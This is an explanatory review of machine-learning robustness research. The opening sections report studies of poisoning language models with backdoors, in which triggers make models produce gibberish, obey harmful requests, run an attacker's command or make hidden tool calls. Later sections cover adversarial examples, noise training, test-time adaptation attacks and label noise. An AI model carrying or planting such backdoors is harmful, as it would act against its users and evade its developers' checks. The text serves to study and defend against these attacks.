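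Researchers long described the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

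At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the required percentage had been constant, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In another experiment, they trained a half-finished model to switch from English to German after a trigger, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. The attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps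 because a model needs several successive updates to learn the behaviour.

A likely reason the number matters more than the percentage is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against the behaviour. With the level-crossing signs, by contrast, the attacker had to match the number of correctly labelled photographs, which increases as the dataset grows. Using a percentage can make a backdoor attack seem harder on a larger dataset, even though the attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to plant them.

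Rando and Tramèr's experiments, which produced the figure of about 5% for preference data, did not vary the amount of clean data separately, so they don't show whether a larger preference dataset would require more poisoned comparisons.

### What limits the constant-number result

Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, says the number 250 applies only to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The study did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed.

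Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour and a longer training process. They poisoned the pretraining data of models that later learned to operate a computer, so that a trigger would make the models run an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the backdoor remained even though all later training, including safety training, used clean data. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion.

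Far fewer poisoned documents had a much weaker effect. In a series of single training runs with a rarer trigger, the success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned and 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model, so this doesn't contradict the finding that the number of documents matters more than the percentage. But it shows that the number needed can depend heavily on the behaviour, the trigger and the later training. The content of the documents matters too. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and the more common trigger, the success rate was 92.7% with one style of poisoned document and 3.2% with another.

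*SilentCall* (2026) found another threshold in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The poisoned examples were meant to teach the model to make hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The percentage of poisoned data showed no steady relationship with success, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

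There is also no simple rule for which models are vulnerable. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked almost every time on some models, but only 2–15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Yet that model was among the most vulnerable to a backdoor that stopped it from refusing requests.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

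Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make poisoned examples far more effective. They instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples never answered ordinary questions in German.

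They then added 100,000 similar number lists, which were written without the German instruction and for users with other names or no name. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The longer training did not explain the change, because training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Even with 20 times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time.

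The table shows the results of this and three other experiments. In each, the test prompts or images contained the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete names of birds | Answers as if from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | Harmful or otherwise misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
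| Handwritten digits with a white patch, mislabelled as 7 | Reads other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating experiment kept the dataset at 970 examples and replaced 80% of the poisoned ones with clean ones, so fewer poisoned examples did more harm. Before any of this training, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so the effect was much smaller than in the other experiments. The digit experiment shows that the effect isn't specific to language models. It measured whether the patch also affected digits the attacker had never poisoned. The model almost always read the patched versions of the poisoned digits as 7, with or without clean data.

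Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned number-list example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model can associate German with either. Training favours small changes, and associating German with the task requires a smaller change because the task is a much larger part of each example. The ordinary test questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. If the training data also includes clean number lists without German, the task can no longer explain the German, and only the name can.

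The regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists associating the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. These constants were not measured, so the agreement with the experiment only roughly supports the explanation.

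The formula also suggests how this result fits with Souly and colleagues' finding. When matching clean data is plentiful, the last term almost disappears, and the strength depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise the strength above 0.06. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

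Clean data doesn't always have this effect. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, and so did removing the names from the examples. The backdoor also weakened once the data was so diluted that the average training step included less than one poisoned example. Another small model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data, a result the regression model can't explain. The language experiments used only these two small models, and mostly fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of added parameters, so it is unclear whether the effect would occur in large models or during pretraining.

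Where the effect occurs, developers can't establish that a batch of data is safe by training a model on that batch alone. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models, and the same problem could arise there without an attacker. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if one specialist had an unintended trait, its subject area could act as the trigger and the other specialists' outputs as the clean data. The new model might then show the trait only in that subject, and tests on other subjects would miss it.

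## Does a model hardened against natural noise also resist adversarial inputs?

A classifier trained on clean data can fail on corrupted inputs. Developers can prepare it for noise and blur by training it on examples of them, but an attacker will look for whatever change it handles worst. Training on noisy images makes small adversarial changes somewhat less effective, but the protection is limited. One method of coping with natural faults also gives attackers a new vulnerability to exploit.

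### Average error and worst-case error

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over a fixed family of corruptions, E[P(f(c(X)) = Y)], where f is the classifier, Y is the correct label, c is a corruption such as fog, and E averages over the family. Adversarial robustness is the share of inputs with no error nearby, P(d(X) > ε), where d(X) is the distance from an input to the closest one that the classifier gets wrong and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Both definitions assume that the change does not alter the correct label.

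Average error and worst-case error can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose there are 1,000 small ways to alter each of 100 photographs of road signs. Classifier A errs on 10 of the alterations to every photograph, so its average error is 1%, but its worst-case error is 100% because an attacker can choose one of those 10 each time. Classifier B errs on every alteration of five photographs and never on the rest, so its average and worst-case errors are both 5%.

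ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, is the usual test of average error. It applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five severities. They include noise, blur, weather such as snow and frost, and digital damage such as heavy compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar ones. It scores each network relative to AlexNet, an early image classifier. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs but 77% as many on corrupted ones, so corruption removed much of its advantage.

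To measure worst-case error, researchers have to search for adversarial examples. The usual method calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows how the loss would change if each number in the picture changed slightly. The search moves the picture a little in the direction that raises the loss fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats, staying within the permitted distance of the original. The search can miss errors, so measured robustness can be too high.

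### Chosen steps and random steps

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples and errors on noisy inputs come from the same weakness. It starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two classes is flat.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose Gaussian noise changes every number independently, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and the classifier then errs 1% of the time. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the photograph across it. That part has a standard deviation of 0.1 however many numbers the picture contains. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 0.233 away. The general formula is:

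distance to the boundary = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate in noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, which is −2.33 for 1%.

The length of the random noise (the square root of the sum of all the squared changes) is about 0.1 × √150,528, or 38.8. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary needs a step of only 0.233, which is about 167 times shorter. Changing about 3,500 of the 150,528 numbers by 1/255, the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record, would make a step of this length. Ford and colleagues give the same calculation for pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, where the attacker's step is about 24 times shorter than the noise. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so the attacker's advantage is greater on larger pictures.

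Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes them. For each test picture, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to what the formula predicted. In a separate example, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" error would be 0.246 away, and the search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error only 0.024 away, where the network answered "indri", a kind of lemur, so an attacker who would accept any wrong answer could succeed with a much smaller change.

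A theorem about Gaussian distributions gives a related result for classifiers with decision boundaries of any shape. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy versions of an image, at least half of those versions lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified image. With σ = 0.1, raising that distance to 0.5 would require an error rate below about 1 in 3.5 million.

However, the theorem covers pictures that already contain noise, while an attacker usually starts with a clean one. A classifier could make errors in heavy noise but none on pictures close to the clean one. Ford and colleagues found an exception of roughly this kind, a network for reading handwritten digits that adversarial training had made more resistant to small changes but no more accurate in noise. The claim that noise and adversarial inputs are one problem therefore depends on how real networks behave.

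Ordinary and adversarial errors can also look very different. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled visual task and approximated training on unlimited data. Ordinary errors tended to lie near the true boundary between classes, on pictures that people also find harder. Adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only pictures that the task might produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The errors that remained were mostly near the true boundary.

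### Training on noise

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. The table shows its accuracy on some ImageNet-C corruptions, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
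| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Changed contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Gaussian noise, then light JPEG compression | 36.6% | 40.3% |

Training on noise made the network much better at handling noise, slightly better with blur, and worse with fog and contrast. Even the gain on noise shrank from 27 percentage points to less than 4 on the public ImageNet-C files, which have light JPEG compression whose effects are hard for people to see.

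Noise training also gave some protection against attacks. In experiments on small images, it increased the distance to the nearest errors, though adversarial training increased it more. The linear formula suggests why much larger gains are hard to get this way. A classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.4, the strongest noise in Ford and colleagues' training, would have a boundary 0.93 away. To increase that distance to 3, it would need the same error rate at σ = 1.29, when the typical change to each pixel value is larger than the full range from black to white. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

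Testing a supposed defence on noisy inputs is still a useful check. Several published defences only disrupted the gradient, so searches missed errors that were still there. Ford and colleagues tested a number of these defences and found that none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. But passing such a check doesn't prove that a defence works. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made a network's answers much more stable under small everyday changes.

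### Broader training data

Noise and fog added by software are only substitutes for the conditions in which a model is used. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to new, unmodified photographs. One set, ImageNetV2, came from repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's test set. Another, ObjectNet, shows household objects in varied places and from unusual angles.

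Classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet also tend to be more accurate on new photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as a classifier's accuracy on the new photographs beyond what its ImageNet score predicts. For example, if classifiers that score 80% on ImageNet usually score 70% on the new photographs, one of them that scores 73% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

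Robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. These figures don't contradict the findings of Ford and colleagues, who compared noise with attacks and did not test new photographs. But they mean that a good score on either artificial test is weak evidence that a model will perform well in a new setting.

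Adversarial training helped in some cases. On sets of nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained networks had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But their baseline accuracy was lower, and on the first dataset they still scored an average of 8.5 points below comparable ordinary networks. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained network beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points.

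Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several kinds of new photographs, and the gains were small. The best network, trained with a collection of 300 million images, reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same collection had no effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, using fewer images lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone doesn't seem to explain the gains.

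Models that learn from both images and text later did much better on new photographs. In 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. CLIP and a network trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet and the other network only 32.6%. CLIP was still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 could reduce its ImageNet accuracy to about zero, although adversarial fine-tuning restored part of it.

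### Adversarial training and misleading backgrounds

In adversarial training, developers search for an adversarial version of each training picture and teach the model to label it correctly. This reduces worst-case error more reliably than training on random noise, but many errors remain. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, when the attacker could change each color value by up to 8/255 of its range. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and Ford and colleagues found that it could make a model handle a natural corruption worse. Under the most severe contrast change, their adversarially trained network labeled 55% of small pictures correctly, compared with 86% for an ordinary network.

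In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) identify another drawback of adversarial training. It can make a model rely more on cues that tend to accompany the right answer but don't determine it. To illustrate their explanation, suppose the road-sign classifier uses two features, the shape of the sign and whether a junction is visible. In the training data, both features are +1 for "must stop" signs and −1 for other signs, but only the shape determines the correct answer. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers "must stop" if the total is positive.

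With weights of 1 for shape and 0 for junction, the classifier ignores the junction. Weights of ½ and ½ give the same totals on the training data. Suppose an attacker can change the features by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The attacker can then move the first classifier's total by up to ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to spread the change over two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second set of weights. With those weights, a stop sign with no junction gets a total of zero because its two features cancel out.

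If the attacker can alter every feature by up to ε (a limit on the ℓ∞ norm), using the junction gives no extra protection, because the attacker can move the total by ε with either set of weights. But if the junction feature were +3 or −3, a weight of 1/6 would have the same effect as a weight of ½ did before. The attacker could then move the total by only 0.67ε, so using the junction would again give extra protection.

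Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet-C, the networks' accuracy stayed roughly in proportion to their accuracy on clean pictures. On ObjectNet, where objects no longer appear against their usual backgrounds, it fell more than proportionally. In another test, the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds that were either typical of their class or random. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy more for nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks than for ordinary networks, but this was true of only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

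A misleading cue can improve a model's accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues slightly tinted the pictures in CIFAR-10, so that one half of the classes was usually red and the other usually green. The more consistently the tints matched these groups, the more accurate the network was under attack, provided the test pictures were tinted the same way.

The trade-off does not always occur. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed linear classifiers with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. An ℓ2 attacker makes the larger change to the feature the classifier relies on more, which makes the other feature relatively more useful. An ℓ∞ attacker changes both by the same amount, which removes a larger share of the weaker signal. Training on ℓ∞ attacks can therefore reduce the model's dependence on the misleading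 feature if the reliable feature separates the classes more clearly.

Wang and colleagues found that this benefit could persist even when the misleading feature was almost always right in training. The benefit appeared for a wider range of features when the correlation was more moderate. But when the misleading feature was both clearer and almost always right, both kinds of attack made the classifier less accurate on balanced test data. The experiments used only linear models and synthetic data. Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to measure how clearly each feature separates the classes in real data, so developers may be unable to predict which result they will get.

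### Changes that should not alter the answer

A worst-case test is fair only if the attacker's changes leave the correct answer unchanged, and limiting the size of those changes can't ensure this. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a rose hip. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a saturation change each altered some pixel value by as much as 240/255, but the fruit was still recognisable. Another change with the same maximum turned the photograph into a picture of a different class. Any limit that allows the blur therefore also allows changes that should alter a good classifier's answer.

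Muthukumar and colleagues instead measure how far a change moves a picture towards pictures of other classes. The result depends on the direction of the change, which they call anisotropy, and on the picture itself, which they call locality. In their ImageNet experiments, they compare each picture with 50 training pictures from every other class. The threat of a change δ is the largest value, over all these comparison pictures, of:

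max(δ·u, 0) / g

where u is the direction of the comparison picture, δ·u is how far the change moves in that direction, and g is half the distance to the comparison picture. A threat of 1 means that the change has gone halfway to a picture of another class.

Suppose the nearest comparison picture is at a distance of 100. Gaussian noise of length 38.8 will almost always move a picture less than 0.5 towards any of the 49,950 comparison pictures, so its threat is below 0.01. A change of the same length aimed straight at the nearest comparison picture has a threat of 0.78. The adversarial step, of length 0.233, has a threat below 0.005 in any direction. By this measure, a good classifier should withstand both the noise and the adversarial step, but a classifier that withstands the noise may still fail on the adversarial step.

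In tests with 30 types of corruption, this measure separated most common corruptions from changes of class about as well as DreamSim, a measure based on human judgements of similarity. But it rated some severe weather and digital effects as highly threatening even though they did not change the correct label. Muthukumar and colleagues also note that progress on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, has slowed, and they doubt that perfect scores under distance limits are achievable or even desirable. Bartoldson and colleagues' results support that doubt. They estimated that people would score only about 90% on the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, because some of the permitted changes make the original label wrong.

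### Randomized smoothing and abstention

Randomized smoothing turns accuracy in noise into a guarantee against small attacks. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a share μ of the noisy copies receive a different label, no change shorter than −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) can alter the most common label. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the guaranteed distance is 0.233. This equals the distance in the linear example because a flat boundary is the worst case for smoothing.

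The guarantee requires many predictions for each input, because the classifier has to estimate μ from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the guaranteed distance at σ = 0.1 is about 0.25, with 99.9% confidence. If 100,000 copies all agree, the distance is still only 0.38. Stronger noise can extend the guarantee, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. The guarantee only covers changes up to a certain length, so it doesn't cover fog or a tilted sign, which can change a picture by far more. It also doesn't ensure that the original answer was right.

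A classifier can also abstain, for example when its confidence falls below a threshold. This can catch natural faults that make the classifier less certain. One of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks correctly classified a noisy picture of a space shuttle with 99% confidence. After the picture was lightly compressed, the network classified it as a submarine with 52% confidence. A threshold of 60% would have accepted the first answer and withheld the second.

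Abstention is less reliable against attackers, who can search for inputs that produce confident mistakes. They may also try to lower the model's confidence so that it abstains. For a car approaching a road sign, abstention is safe only if the car has another way to determine what to do.

### Attacks on test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the inputs it receives, without needing their labels. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature using its average and standard deviation. These values normally come from the training data. Fog may shift a feature in every picture, and recalculating the average from a batch of foggy pictures can largely undo the shift. Some methods also update the model's parameters, for example to make its predictions more confident.

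This makes each answer depend on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose a network is more likely to answer "must stop" when a certain feature is above the batch average. The feature averages 1 across 190 ordinary photographs, one of which has a value of 1.5. If an attacker submits ten pictures with a value of 21, the average for all 200 rises to 2, and the unaltered photograph with a value of 1.5 is now below average. In effect, the attacker has poisoned the data that the model learns from after deployment.

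Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated such attacks in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. Ten malicious pictures in a batch of 200 made the model give a chosen ImageNet-C photograph a chosen wrong label in 93–99% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods it used. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10-C, ten malicious pictures succeeded in only 23–26% of trials, but 40 succeeded in 83–93%. In an attack on the whole batch, 20 malicious pictures raised one method's error rate on the other ImageNet-C photographs from 48% to 79%.

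Malicious pictures can look like natural corruption. Wu and colleagues put pictures with artificial snow, optimised for the attack, into batches of snowy photographs. With 20 malicious pictures in a batch, the attack succeeded in 64–68% of trials.

The most effective defences limited how far the model could adapt. Wu and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with averages that gave 60% of the weight to the training data and 40% to the incoming batch. This cut the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious pictures to about 20%, without noticeably lowering accuracy on corrupted photographs. They warn that an attacker with more malicious pictures might still succeed.

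These experiments gave the attacker unusual access to the model's current parameters and the other users' inputs. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that assuming such access exaggerates the danger. Their attacker knows only the original model, the attacker's own inputs and the answers to them. Under these limits, adaptation methods withstood existing attacks better than earlier studies had suggested. Su and colleagues also designed a stronger attack for the same conditions, so their results don't show that adaptation is safe.

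Some of the features that made adaptation methods more robust are simple to add. A model can average its parameters over time, occasionally restore some of them to their original values, or ignore inputs it is uncertain about when it updates itself. Ignoring those inputs works against attackers who try to make the model uncertain, but Su and colleagues also tested inputs that make it confident in a wrong answer.

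Later attacks are more selective. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports a success rate of around 90% on inputs containing a trigger, while the overall mix of the model's answers stayed close to normal. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends poisoning to systems that adapt a shared model for individual users.

Attacks through a shared batch require the attacker's inputs to be in the same batch as the victim's. A service could prevent this by adapting its model to each input separately, so that one user's pictures could not affect another user's answers. However, Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse than those that adapt to a whole batch.

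## What happens when several corruptions act at once?

Real data often contain more than one corruption. For example, rain may blur a photograph, an annotator may misread it, and software may compress the file before training. Corruptions can follow one another, as these do, or act separately on inputs and labels. They can also act at different times, as when mistakes in the training labels make the finished model easier to attack. The combined harm can be larger or smaller than the separate harms suggest, so testing each corruption alone isn't enough to predict it.

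### Corruptions in sequence

Suppose a collection contains 500 photographs of "must stop" signs and 500 of other signs. Annotators correctly label the other signs "need not stop", but give the same label to 20% of the "must stop" signs, so 600 photographs carry that label, 100 of them wrongly. An engineer then deletes half of these 600 photographs to save storage, including about 50 of the wrongly labelled ones.

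Now suppose the engineer works first, using a reliable map of sign locations to delete half of the "need not stop" signs. The annotators then mislabel 100 of the 500 "must stop" signs, and all 100 errors stay in the data.

| Order | Photographs left | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, then deletion | 700 | 50 | 7.1% |
| Deletion, then labelling | 750 | 100 | 13.3% |

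Someone who knew both rates but not the order could therefore misjudge the error rate by a factor of almost two.

Order matters for images too. If a camera adds independent noise to every pixel and software then blurs the picture by averaging blocks of four pixels, the blur halves the standard deviation of the noise. If the lens causes the blur before the sensor adds the noise, the noise keeps its full strength. When corruptions are written as kernel matrices, reversing their order means multiplying the matrices in the opposite order, which usually gives a different result. The order makes no difference if one corruption changes only the input, the other changes only the label, and neither depends on what the other changes. For example, the order of rain and random misclicks doesn't matter if the rain doesn't cause any of the misclicks.

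Some recent systems model corruptions as occurring in a fixed order. In *No Frames, Just Frequencies*, Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026) adapt the vision model in a pair of smart glasses to changing conditions. They assume that weather comes first, followed by blur, noise and digital effects such as pixelation, with at most one corruption at each stage. The glasses send a paired phone a short numerical summary of each picture's coarse and fine detail. The phone estimates which corruption occurred at each stage and applies the same sequence to clean labelled pictures it already stores. It then retrains a small part of the model on these corrupted pictures and sends the new parameters back to the glasses.

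On 63 mixtures of ImageNet-C corruptions, this method achieved 93–95% of the accuracy gain of an idealised version that adapted with correct labels. A common alternative, which makes the model's predictions on the incoming pictures more confident, clearly helped only one of the three networks and was unstable on the other two. But the test mixtures used the same four stages, in the same order, as the mixtures that trained the phone's estimator, and the only "weather" was a change in brightness. So the results don't show how well the method would work on corruptions that arrived in a different order or were missing from its list.

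### When degraded inputs cause wrong labels

An annotator may mislabel a degraded image, so corruption in the input can also cause corruption in the label. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, created such errors deliberately. They corrupted images from CIFAR-10, had four image classifiers label each one, and used the answer of one classifier chosen at random as the label. Because they chose the type and severity of the corruption, they could trace the wrong labels to a cause.

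The type of corruption determined which wrong labels appeared. Changing the brightness barely altered how often each CIFAR-10 label occurred, while pixelation shifted many labels towards a few classes. Severe noise tended to produce "frog", and blur often produced "cat". The effect also depended on the dataset. Changing the brightness of handwritten digits shifted many labels to 8.

Methods designed for noisy labels can fail on these patterns. Co-Teaching trains two networks, and each picks the examples with the smallest loss for the other to learn from. This assumes that wrong labels are harder to fit. The table compares Co-Teaching with plain training. In the first row, which comes from an older benchmark, imperfect classifiers labelled uncorrupted pictures. In the other rows, the classifiers labelled corrupted pictures. The networks in every row then trained on the original pictures with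 these labels.

| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Label that gained most | Accuracy with plain training | Accuracy with Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | Truck, +8 points | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Low contrast | 47.3% | Cat, +19 points | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.2% | Frog, +22 points | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Pixelation | 58.2% | Truck, +20 points | 46.5% | 27.1% |

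When 10–20% of the labels were wrong, Co-Teaching did better than plain training on both benchmarks. At higher rates, the share of wrong labels poorly predicted how well Co-Teaching worked.

Islam and colleagues explain the failures by noting that a wrong label can match the corrupted picture, which makes the label easy to learn. The low-contrast results fit this explanation, because Co-Teaching's accuracy fell from 42.8% to 22.1% when it trained on the corrupted pictures instead of the original ones. With Gaussian noise, however, its accuracy was about equally low whether it trained on the original pictures (44.9%) or the noisy ones (44.7%). The concentration of errors in one class probably matters too. About a third of the pictures with Gaussian noise were labelled "frog", and only 24% of those showed a frog.

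When the researchers kept only pictures that all four classifiers had originally labelled correctly, severe pixelation still made 52.7% of the labels wrong, and Co-Teaching still failed. The errors therefore did not come only from ambiguous pictures. But the annotators were classifiers, and a different set might have favoured different classes. People might also make different mistakes on badly degraded pictures.

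Developers can also alter pictures deliberately after labelling, through data augmentation, and every altered copy inherits any error in the original label. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, model this as a label-noise kernel followed by an augmentation kernel. They discuss earlier experiments in which augmentation greatly improved accuracy even when 80% of the labels were wrong, but helped little, or did harm, when the errors were related to what the pictures showed. A model can still learn with 80% of labels wrong because, with ten classes and random errors, the right label appears 20% of the time and each wrong one only about 9%. Zheng and Teng conclude that augmentation makes learning less stable, because it weakens their theoretical bounds on a model's error. However, a weaker bound means only that the theory guarantees less, not that the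 error is higher.

### Label noise and corrections for distribution shift

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Transfer Learning with Label Noise* that label noise does not affect the weights that correct for covariate shift, because those weights depend only on the inputs. But label noise can still harm a classifier trained with them. Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of dark photographs and no others. If 10% of the training photographs are dark, 4% of all labels are wrong. When the car starts night deliveries, the correction multiplies the weight of each dark photograph by six, so dark photographs make up 60% of the total weight and wrong labels make up 24%.

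Noise can spoil the correction for label shift. The usual method estimates the class frequencies that would explain the new inputs. Suppose a red border is visible on 90% of "must stop" signs and 10% of other signs, and on 34% of all signs in a new district. If p is the share of "must stop" signs in that district, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.34, so p is 30%.

The calculation goes wrong if annotators recorded 20% of the "must stop" signs as "need not stop". Half of the training signs were truly "must stop", so one in six of the signs labelled "need not stop" is really a "must stop" sign, and 23.3% of the signs with that label have a red border instead of 10%. The equation becomes 0.9p + 0.233(1 − p) = 0.34, and the estimate falls to 16%. Yu and colleagues note that the calculation still works if errors are equally likely in both directions and the class frequencies have not changed, but then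 there is no shift to correct.

They show how to correct the estimate when the error rates are known. In the example, 40% of the training signs are labeled "must stop" and the method estimates a share of 16%, so it multiplies the weight of those signs by 0.4 and the weight of the others by 1.4. Since 80% of true "must stop" signs have that label and 20% have the other, their share changes by a factor of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.6. Multiplying their original share of 50% by 0.6 gives the correct share, 30%. The method requires that the classes have sufficiently distinct input distributions and that the chance of a labeling error depend only on the true label. In practice, developers also have to estimate the error rates.

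### How wrong training labels help attackers

Large neural networks can fit every label in a noisy training set and still be accurate on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it can leave a network open to attack. A network that fits a wrong label misclassifies that training example. An attacker can then take any similar input that the network classifies correctly and alter it to match the mislabelled example, or nearly match it. Ordinary inputs rarely match the example that closely, so a standard test may not reveal the problem.

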